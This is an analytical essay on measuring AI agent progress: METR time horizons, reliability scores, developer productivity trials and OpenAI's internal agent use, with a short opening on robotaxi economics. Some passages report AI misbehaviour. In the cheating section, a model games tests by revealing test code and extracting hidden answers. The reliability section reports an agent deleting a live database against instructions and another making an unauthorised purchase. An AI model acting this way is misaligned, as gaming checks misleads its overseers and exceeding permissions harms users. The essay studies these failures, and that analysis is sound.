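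A robotaxi can be profitable even if the vehicle is expensive. Suppose it costs $100,000 more than an ordinary car and lasts five years, adding $20,000 a year. If it works 12 hours a day and replaces a driver who costs $20 an hour, it saves almost $88,000 a year in wages. But that assumes there are enough passengers. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of Waymo's miles in California were driven without a passenger. Human taxi drivers also cover some empty miles, so this is not purely a cost of automation, but the fare for each mile with a passenger has to cover almost two miles of driving.

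In October 2025 Karpathy called robotaxi deployments "pretty minimal" and said they were not yet economical. They are still minimal by his standard, which is self-driving on such a scale that people no longer need a driving licence. In early 2026 Waymo's cars drove just over 4 million miles a week. At that rate they would cover less than 0.01% of the more than 3 trillion miles Americans drive each year. Robotaxis may also still be uneconomical, but this can't be confirmed from published accounts, which combine Waymo with other businesses.

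A service that is tiny nationally can still matter to the people who compete with it. Ride-hailing drivers in Los Angeles have worked and earned less since Waymo arrived, according to data from the company Gridwise described in *Waymo may be reshaping the economics for LA Uber and Lyft drivers* (Tidmarsh, 2026). Other changes in the city could also have contributed.

Privately owned cars are the strongest candidate for a sudden national change. Owners save little time if they must constantly supervise the software, but they get the whole journey back once they no longer have to. Robotaxi companies must buy each car they add to their fleets, whereas Tesla has already sold millions of cars that can run some version of its driving software. If the software became safe enough and regulators agreed, an update could remove the need for supervision in many of them at once, although some older cars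 might need new hardware. Tesla is starting on a much smaller scale. It has invited selected customers to buy a Cybercab for $29,990 plus a monthly subscription, with the first deliveries planned mainly for Austin in December 2026, according to Teslarati's *Tesla Cybercab without steering wheel and pedals expands public rides to Dallas* (2026).

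## Language-model agents on tests of long tasks

Engineers can judge a self-driving car by how far it drives between failures. The closest equivalent for language-model agents is METR's time horizon. An agent's time horizon is the task length, measured by how long skilled humans take, at which its success rate falls to 50% or 80%.

On November 20, 2026, METR published a large update of its tests, in which Kinniment and colleagues focused on abilities that matter for AI research. They added more open-ended tasks and tasks that take people far longer than those in the original set, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially on tasks that software can score. The article gives a doubling time of four months for METR's original chart, close to the 3.6 months used in the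 earlier estimates of how long a transition takes.

The models did worse on work that needs judgment. In one task they designed new tests for AI models, and METR's staff rated the designs. The staff considered none of the designs useful, but they rated the work of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Someone who counted only useful designs would have seen no progress that year, even though the designs had improved a good deal. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

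METR (2026) had used a similar mixture in September, when it tested Opus 5.5 before the model's release. One of the five tasks was a low-budget version of a competition to train a small language model as fast as possible, which can be scored by timing the training. Another used a collection of conceptual arguments that people had rated. METR had ten business days for the testing, and Anthropic could review and edit the summary.

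Training is one likely reason for the difference. Reinforcement learning works well in mathematics and programming because software can check the answers, but it is harder to apply to choosing between research directions, where success is poorly defined or takes months to confirm. Slow feedback also makes errors harder to fix, because a bad research plan may look fine until the end.

### From timed tasks to a time horizon

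METR first finds out how long each task takes people. It pays professionals with about five years of relevant experience to do the tasks as fast as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the successful times. If two people succeed, one in an hour and the other in four, the task counts as two hours long. Where METR has no reliable times, it uses experts' estimates or times from its own quality checks.

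The tasks have to vary greatly in length to measure both weak and strong models. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* says that METR's 2025 study combined three sets of tasks. One contained 66 single-step tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, and another contained research problems on which most experts can make progress in eight hours.

METR then connects a model to software that lets it use tools, and fixes avoidable problems on a small set of practice tasks. It runs the agent six times on each task in a separate, larger set, for about 1,000 runs in all. Reviewers check for cheating and for runs in which the agent had too small a budget.

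Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. It can be written as

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^a)

where S is the success rate on tasks of length t, H is the 50% time horizon and a sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is H / 4^(1/a), because 80% success means odds of 4 to 1. For OpenAI's GPT-5, METR's figures were 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, as tdo (2025), in *tdko's Shortform*, reported on LessWrong. These values make a about 0.81. The curve then predicts 26% success on eight-hour tasks and gives a 99% horizon of about half a minute.

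METR does not publish 99% horizons. To do so, it would need many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few broken tasks could change the result greatly.

The horizon measures how difficult a task is, so an agent with a two-hour horizon doesn't necessarily work for two hours. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. METR doesn't count a large batch of separate jobs as one long task. It would treat 1,000 one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because many workers could share them. This is reasonable for measuring difficulty, but it leaves out a case in which compounding is severe. An agent that solves each problem 99% of the time, with independent errors, would get all 1,000 right in about one of every 23,000 attempts at the full set.

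### How uncertain the longest horizons are

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives 50% horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The last two models came out 14 months apart, so their horizons imply a doubling every three and a half months. But METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, so the doubling time could be anywhere from about two to five months.

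The interval is so wide because METR needs both tasks that a model fails and tasks that it solves, and Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest ones. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) described even this larger set as nearly saturated. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

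Larger figures on that scale are therefore extrapolations. Naam describes one by Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, who estimated that the best available models could complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours. Todd based this estimate on Anthropic's internal index of model ability, which is much weaker evidence than running agents on tasks of that length.

The long-run trend is steadier than the estimates for single models. When METR changed its tasks and software in January, the doubling time since 2019 stayed at 196 days. This is weaker evidence of stability than it seems, because METR reused its earlier values for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 instead of testing those models again.

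### Human times and artificial tasks

METR's times come from people who are new to each project, like freelancers or recent hires. METR thinks its figures probably overestimate how long a task takes someone who already knows the work. Naam cites an estimate that a specialist may be up to ten times faster.

If every task really took a tenth of the time METR assumes, the horizon of Opus 4.6 would be 72 minutes instead of 12 hours. At one doubling every four months, agents would reach any given horizon about 13 months later than the chart shows. The doubling time and the ratio between the 50% and 80% horizons would stay the same, but an error that grew with the length of the task would change both.

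Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that we can learn almost nothing from the results about whether AI will soon replace many workers. He objects that METR timed a small, biased sample of people and many of its tasks are unrealistic. METR itself lists several ways its tasks differ from real work. A program can score every task, no task involves other agents, and few require careful use of a limited resource or carry a penalty for mistakes.

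The lack of punishment for mistakes matters most for compounding, because an agent that can retry after a mistake would have a shorter horizon on work where one wrong step ruins the result. Other differences between the tests and real work also seem to favour the agents. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the whole result instead of relying on an automatic score.

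Witkin goes too far, though, in doubting that the chart measures anything of substance. A model that solves tasks another can't, under the same conditions, is better at that kind of work. It is much harder to know what a 12-hour horizon means for an ordinary job. METR expects horizons on different kinds of valuable work to vary by several orders of magnitude.

### Runs in which the agent cheats

An agent can also get a high score without doing the work. METR (2026) started measuring the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June but found that the result depended heavily on how METR detected and treated cheating. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions to reveal the tests it would have to pass. In another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

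A small example shows how much the scoring can matter. Suppose an agent honestly solves 40% of eight-hour tasks, cheats on 20% and fails the other 40%. On METR's average slope, its 50% horizon depends on what happens to the runs with cheating:

| Treatment of runs with cheating | Success rate at eight hours | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 40% | 5 hours |
| Leave them out | 50% | 8 hours |
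| Count them as successes | 60% | 13 hours |

Someone who wants to know whether the agent will do a job should count cheating as failure, because the customer doesn't get the work. Scoring it this way may underestimate what the agent can do, since it might have solved some of the tasks it cheated on if cheating had been impossible. METR also suspects that its own prompts affect how often models cheat.

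### The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons

A constant hazard rate would make the 50% horizon about 3.1 times as long as the 80% horizon, but the ratio in METR's estimates is larger. The table uses the figures that tdo reported for GPT-5 and OpenAI's o3 and that The Decoder reported for Claude Opus 4.5, along with the earlier figures for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The values for Opus 4.6 come from a newer set of tasks.

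| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 minutes | 15 minutes | 3.9 |
| o3 | 1 hour 32 minutes | 20 minutes | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12 hours | Just over an hour | About 10 |

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, which appeared as a large jump on the main chart. But the 80% horizon grew by only two minutes, so people who needed an agent to succeed four times out of five gained almost nothing.

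The ratio seems to grow as models improve, but that may not be a real trend. In METR's check described earlier, which counted every run on a short task as a success, the ratio for Opus 4.6 was only about four, so much of the gap came from failures on tasks that should have been easy. METR is right to remove these failures if broken tasks caused them. But if the agent overlooked an instruction, it will do the same at work, and users will experience the larger gap.

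METR also reports that the 50% and 80% horizons have grown at very similar rates over the long run, which would mean that the 80% horizon mainly lags behind the 50% horizon. If the 50% horizon is ten times as long as the 80% horizon and both double every four months, the lag is about 13 months, compared with six and a half months under a constant hazard rate.

The 80% horizon can also catch up quickly. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario of very fast AI progress, included a curve that reached about four hours at the end of 2025. When GPT-5 managed 25 minutes that August, a commenter on tdo's post could not see how any model that year would be eight times better. Opus 4.5 reached only 27 minutes. But in the version of METR's chart that Naam shows, Claude Mythos Preview had an 80% horizon of four hours in early 2026. Part of this rise may come from METR's new tasks, but a forecast based on the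 flat figures of late 2025 would have been far too low.

### Tasks that always succeed and tasks that always fail

In METR's data, an agent's successes also cluster on particular tasks. GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, which is around its 50% horizon. It always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

With METR's usual six runs per task, these results imply a pass^6 (all six attempts succeed) of about 33% and a pass@6 (at least one succeeds) of about 67%. If every attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, pass^6 would be 1.6% and pass@6 would be 98.4%.

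One trial run is therefore informative. If the agent succeeds half the time on the tasks with mixed results, its chance of succeeding twice on a randomly chosen task is 1/3 + 1/3 × 1/4, or about 42%. After a first success, it succeeds again 83% of the time. A firm with a recurring two-hour job could use one trial to help decide whether to keep using the agent, provided the job stays the same and someone can tell whether the first result was right.

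### Measuring reliability apart from accuracy

Success rates also don't measure what happens when an agent fails. Rabanser and colleagues cite a coding assistant from the company Replit that deleted a live database in July 2025 despite explicit instructions not to make such changes. A few months earlier, a journalist asked OpenAI's Operator to find cheap eggs, and it spent $31.43 on a grocery order without his permission. New York City's chatbot for businesses gave different wrong answers to ten journalists who asked it the same question.

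To capture such differences, the researchers divided their four parts of reliability into twelve scores:

| Part | What the scores measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and need similar time and money |
| Robustness | How much of the success rate remains when a tool fails, when data formats or interfaces change, and when the user rephrases the request |
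| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it is higher for successes than for failures, and how far it is from the outcomes overall |
| Safety | Whether the agent stays within its limits, and how much harm its failures do |

The order of actions can matter even if every run succeeds. An agent that sometimes charges a customer's card before checking the stock will cause more trouble if interrupted than one that always checks first.

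The slow rise in reliability described earlier comes from a later version of their paper, which covers 15 models. The February 2026 preprint reported the same pattern in 14 models released over 18 months.

The result partly reflects the decision to measure reliability separately from accuracy. Suppose an old agent always solves 20% of tasks and always fails the other 80%. A new agent always solves 60%, always fails 20% and succeeds half the time on the remaining 20%. The new agent's average success rate is 70%, up from 20%, and users can count on it for three times as many tasks, but its consistency score is 0.8, down from 1.

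The robustness scores also don't show how often an agent succeeds. Each score is the success rate under disturbance divided by the normal success rate, so an agent that drops from 80% to 72% gets the same 0.9 as one that drops from 20% to 18%. This helps show whether disturbances are a particular weakness, but a buyer choosing between these two agents would want the first.

The measured consistency of an agent's outcomes also depends on the formula. The preprint divided the sample variance of a task's results by p̂(1 − p̂), where p̂ is the share of runs that succeeded, and subtracted that ratio from one. With five runs, the sample variance is always 1.25 times p̂(1 − p̂), so every task with mixed results gets the same score, and an agent's score doesn't change when it improves from three successes to four. The later version uses (2p̂ − 1)², and the same improvement raises the score from 0.04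 to 0.36.

Scores between 0 and 1 can also make large improvements look small. If an agent used to lose 10% of its successes when a tool failed and now loses 1%, its losses have fallen tenfold, but its robustness score has risen only from 0.90 to 0.99. That looks like slow progress on a chart next to an accuracy score that has risen from 40% to 70%.

This does not make the finding wrong, since an agent that loses a tenth of its successes whenever a tool fails has a real weakness, even if its average success rate is rising fast. But slow growth in these scores does not mean that agents are becoming useful slowly, because usefulness also depends on accuracy.

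The earlier figures for repeated runs also don't suggest that consistency has stopped improving. For GPT-4o, the share of tasks solved in all eight attempts was 41% of the average success rate. For Claude Opus 5, the share solved in all 20 attempts was 71% of the average. But the equivalent figure for Kimi-K3 was only 31%, and the tests differ, so the comparison over time is rough.

High enough accuracy forces outcomes to become more consistent. The average of (2p̂ − 1)² over all tasks can't be lower than the value the same formula gives for the average success rate. At 70% success this minimum is only 0.16, so consistency can still be low. At 90% it is 0.64, and at 99% it is 0.96. The safety scores have no such minimum, because an agent that fails only once in 100 attempts may delete a database in that one failure.

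## Language-model agents at work

Many programmers say that coding agents became useful within a few weeks around the end of 2025. If they are right, they have already seen the kind of sudden change that error compounding could produce. Records of speed, spending and success rates only partly support their account.

### What programmers noticed

Karpathy was sceptical about agents in October 2025 but changed his mind within three months. In January 2026 he wrote that they had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" in December, according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes mostly in English*. A month later he wrote that coding agents "basically didn't work before December and basically work since", in a post reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says programming is "unrecognizable" now that AI agents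 actually work* describes his example, a video analysis dashboard that an agent built in 30 minutes from a request in plain English. He said it would have taken him a weekend three months earlier.

Others date the change differently. Willison files such posts under a "November 2025 inflection". A programmer writing in *An AI Odyssey, Part 4*, on John D. Cook's blog, noticed two big improvements, one in the summer of 2025 and one in December and January. The programmer roughly estimates that agents helped with 20% of the coding in August and about 60% after the second improvement. Even if that help took no time to supervise, the programmer's own share of the work would have fallen only from 80% to 40%, so output could at most have doubled.

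The speed of progress also surprised forecasters. On January 14, 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, predicted that the best 50% time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Seven weeks later, after METR estimated 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, she raised her guess to more than 100 hours in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026). But METR's estimate was so imprecise that the winter's apparent acceleration could have been a statistical artefact, as Lee pointed out in April.

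### Timing programmers with and without AI

Programmers' impressions are a poor guide to how much time they save, as METR found when it timed them. In a trial in early 2025, experienced developers listed tasks on their own open-source projects, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each one. In August 2025 it started a second trial with ten of the same developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports these results:

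| Developers | Tasks done | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original group | February to June 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Ten from the original group | From August 2025 | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New group | From August 2025 | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

A task that takes one hour without AI would have taken the ten returning developers about 49 minutes with it, and the original group 71 minutes. However, the intervals for both later estimates include zero effect.

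METR thinks the second trial probably underestimates the benefit of AI, because the developers who expected the most from it avoided the trial. Some refused to join if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30–50% of participants withheld some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which made refusing easier. Task times were unreliable too, because developers who ran several agents at once often worked on something else while they waited. A reanalysis by TFD (2026), *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, supports METR's view, estimating a 6% speedup overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to save substantial time.

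The second trial pools months of work, so it can't show whether the improvement came in December, but it does suggest why programmers might remember a sudden change. Suppose a job takes two hours by hand, while instructing an agent and checking its work takes 40 minutes. If the programmer catches every failure and redoes the job by hand, the agent saves time on average once it succeeds more than a third of the time. At a 25% success rate, using the agent takes an average of 130 minutes, so he would do the job himself. At 45%, it takes 106 minutes, so he would use the agent on every such job. He could truthfully say that the agent hadn't worked before and now did, even though his average time per job had fallen by only 14 minutes.

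### Ability, use and revenue

The research institute Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one index of model ability. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that the index has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's version, which uses a different mix of tests, has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the 80% time horizon. By that rule, the horizon would double about every four months at either rate.

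Use and revenue have grown much faster. Anthropic has said its revenue run rate (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) rose from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to over $30 billion in April 2026. The other figures in the table are for OpenAI's researchers. The starting month for agent time comes from Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad* (2026).

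| Measure | Earlier | Later | Approximate doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% horizon implied by Epoch's index | – | – | 4.3 months |
| Anthropic's revenue run rate | $9 billion (end of 2025) | Over $30 billion (April 2026) | 2 months |
| Agent time per researcher per day | 0.5 workdays (May 2026) | 5.7 workdays (October) | 1.4 months |
| Median researcher's daily agent use, at list prices | $1,500 (September) | $2,400 (October) | 1.5 months |

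The index's steady rate gives no sign of the break that should appear if ability had leapt in December. However, Epoch AI's *Our latest work* (2026) reports strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability. It attributes the acceleration to reasoning models, but OpenAI released the first of those a year before the threshold Karpathy describes.

Agent use at OpenAI kept growing long after the winter, so it doesn't point to December as the turning point either. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, describes the median researcher's use of agents at the start of the year as modest. Until June, the agents together worked fewer hours than the research staff. By mid-August they were doing 3.1 workdays for each human workday. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents For More Work* reports a 124-fold rise in output for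 the typical researcher since December, or about seven doublings in eight months, which looks sudden from outside.

Anthropic's revenue is the best evidence for an abrupt change in the months that programmers remember. It more than tripled, while Epoch's index would have risen only about four or five points at its usual pace. Businesses don't keep paying for a tool they consider worthless, although some of the early spending may have been on trials.

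Neither use nor revenue measures how much customers gained. Anthropic said that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. In July 2026, Thomas Kwa of METR calculated from this that coding agents must have at least doubled a researcher's total output, assuming that the code was as good and as concise as before (Kwa 2026). He notes that others at METR disagree. If output only doubled, most of the growth in code did not become growth in research. This would happen, for example, if output rose with the cube root of the amount of code.

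Another way to estimate the gain is to ask people what they would give up to keep their agents. OpenAI asked 101 research staff, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount for three months. If a team's output is proportional to its size, this implies that agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1 / 0.6). However, the question was hypothetical, so nobody had to act on their answer.

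At list prices, using agents this heavily costs $2,400 a day, or $600,000 over 250 working days, so a customer would need a very large benefit to break even. OpenAI runs its own models and doesn't have to pay those prices.

### Why use can grow faster than ability

Some of the change may have come from the software around the models. Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, argues in *Misplaced panic over AI progress* that recent gains probably owe much to tools that run code and verify results. Such tools can make much longer tasks feasible by catching errors before they compound, even if the model is no better. Users would still benefit, because they buy the model and its tools together.

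Users seem to respond to improvements in both the model and the tool built around it. Second Thoughts' *From Compute Overhang to Compute Crunch* describes Anthropic's Claude Code as the almost undisputed leader among coding tools until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 and improved its own tool, Codex. Many insiders then went back to OpenAI. The model and the tool improved at about the same time, so it is unclear which mattered more.

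Revenue also depends on prices and on how much computing each customer buys. An agent that works for half an hour uses far more computing than a chatbot that answers one question. If customers pay by the amount of text the model processes, revenue can multiply when the same people switch from chatbots to agents. Lower prices can make agents worth using on jobs where they previously cost too much, even if their success rate stays the same.

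A company without enough computers to meet demand for its models may see revenue rise suddenly when new capacity becomes available. OpenAI gives a similar warning about its own research. Experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August 2026, but the company's computing capacity had also grown significantly since 2025.

Imitation among programmers could also bring a burst of new users even if agents had not suddenly improved. When someone as well known as Karpathy announces that agents work, other programmers try them again, including people who could have benefited months earlier. As of February 2026, METR put Claude Code's share of changes on the code-sharing site GitHub at about 4%, so imitation could still spread its use much further.

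All of these explanations are plausible, and the public figures don't allow anyone to divide the growth among them.

### OpenAI's own research tasks

OpenAI's records are a more direct measure because they track success on real work. Between March and October 2026, the rate at which agents succeeded without help doubled to 46% on two-to-four-hour research tasks and rose to 35% on four-to-eight-hour tasks.

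Success varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run and serve models | 25% |

An AI program judged the outcomes. For the September report, it estimated how long each task would have taken a person and looked for evidence that the agent had succeeded or failed. OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which can make a large difference to the results. If 46% of the judged tasks succeeded but a quarter of all tasks were too uncertain to judge, the true success rate across all tasks could be from about 35% to 60%. OpenAI updated the method for its November report, so the two sets of figures do not form a single trend.

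The change in the mix of tasks that OpenAI warned of could also have raised the average success rate. Suppose researchers gave agents only two kinds of work, monitoring and serving code. If monitoring grew from 10% of the tasks to 40%, average success would rise from 30% to 47% even if the agents hadn't improved. Something like this may have happened, because OpenAI's September report lists technical help and monitoring among the uses that had grown notably. The report also says that researchers were delegating longer and more complex tasks, which would lower the average.

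The company was measuring its own success with agents it sells, which is a reason for caution, though the low figures for some kinds of work suggest that it did not publish only flattering results. Its staff also complained that work that looked finished could contain mistakes that took substantial effort to correct. A program that judges success from session records may miss such mistakes.

Agents did badly in an outside test of much harder work. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions of two unpublished papers, thousands of dollars of computing and six days. The papers' original authors rejected both attempts. The agents had given up their most ambitious aims within a day, and they finished with more than half of their budget for model use unspent. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the agents' papers,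 which may have made them stricter. Still, a two-hour task may never reveal errors like the agents' failure to change course.

### Whether real work lags behind the tests

Naam argues that tests exaggerate progress. He estimates an 80% time horizon of about 16 minutes from OpenAI's data, after allowing for unclear requests, impossible tasks and faulty tools. For Google's internal work, his estimate is about nine minutes. Estimates based on Epoch's index are roughly nine hours for OpenAI and six hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times as long. A 33-fold gap is about five doublings, or 20 months of progress if horizons double every four months.

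His conclusion depends heavily on the choice of 80%. The values in the table come from fitting a logistic curve, the kind METR uses, to OpenAI's two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as 2.8 and 5.7 hours long.

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on two-to-four-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on four-to-eight-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Fitted 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours |
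| Fitted 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

On these curves, the 50% horizon doubled in about five months, only slightly slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The 80% figures are rough because they come from extending the curves to tasks far shorter than two hours, but the October value matches Naam's estimate. Both sides are therefore partly right, since agents are improving quickly at long tasks but a researcher who needs four successes out of five has gained very little.

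Naam's case is weakened further because agents' success varies by task. They usually succeed at monitoring and usually fail at serving code, so an 80% horizon for all work combined describes neither. Researchers can learn to hand over the monitoring and write the serving code themselves. Naam is mainly arguing against the forecast that agents will soon replace whole research teams, and the combined figure is still the right one for judging that forecast.

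The best reply to him is that agents can be useful without working alone. In OpenAI's September data, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. A measure of unaided work would count the assisted tasks as failures, but the researcher may still have saved hours. In a small OpenAI survey reported by Infobae, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the latest internal model to having a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024.

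METR's investigation of Anthropic supports this reply, though not conclusively. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes METR's estimate that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, mainly through the help it gives human researchers. But METR measured the improvement with an index of test scores, so its estimate can't refute Naam's claim that tests exaggerate. Anthropic also removed much of the most informative evidence from the public version.

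The timing is uncertain too. METR thought that causes other than AI had probably played a large part in the acceleration of late 2025, when programmers noticed the change, but it ruled out faster growth in training computation as a cause. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. He adds that Anthropic was partly catching up with its rivals.

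A more abrupt change could come later, when agents can complete tasks long enough to serve as the parts of a large project. Cotra points out that a one-hour job is almost impossible to divide among several people, but a month-long one usually has parts they can do separately. If agents could consistently complete 80-hour tasks, some of them might manage projects of any length by assigning the parts to others. Errors would then compound only within each part, as long as the managing agents caught the faulty parts. Cotra doubts that this would work completely, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months.
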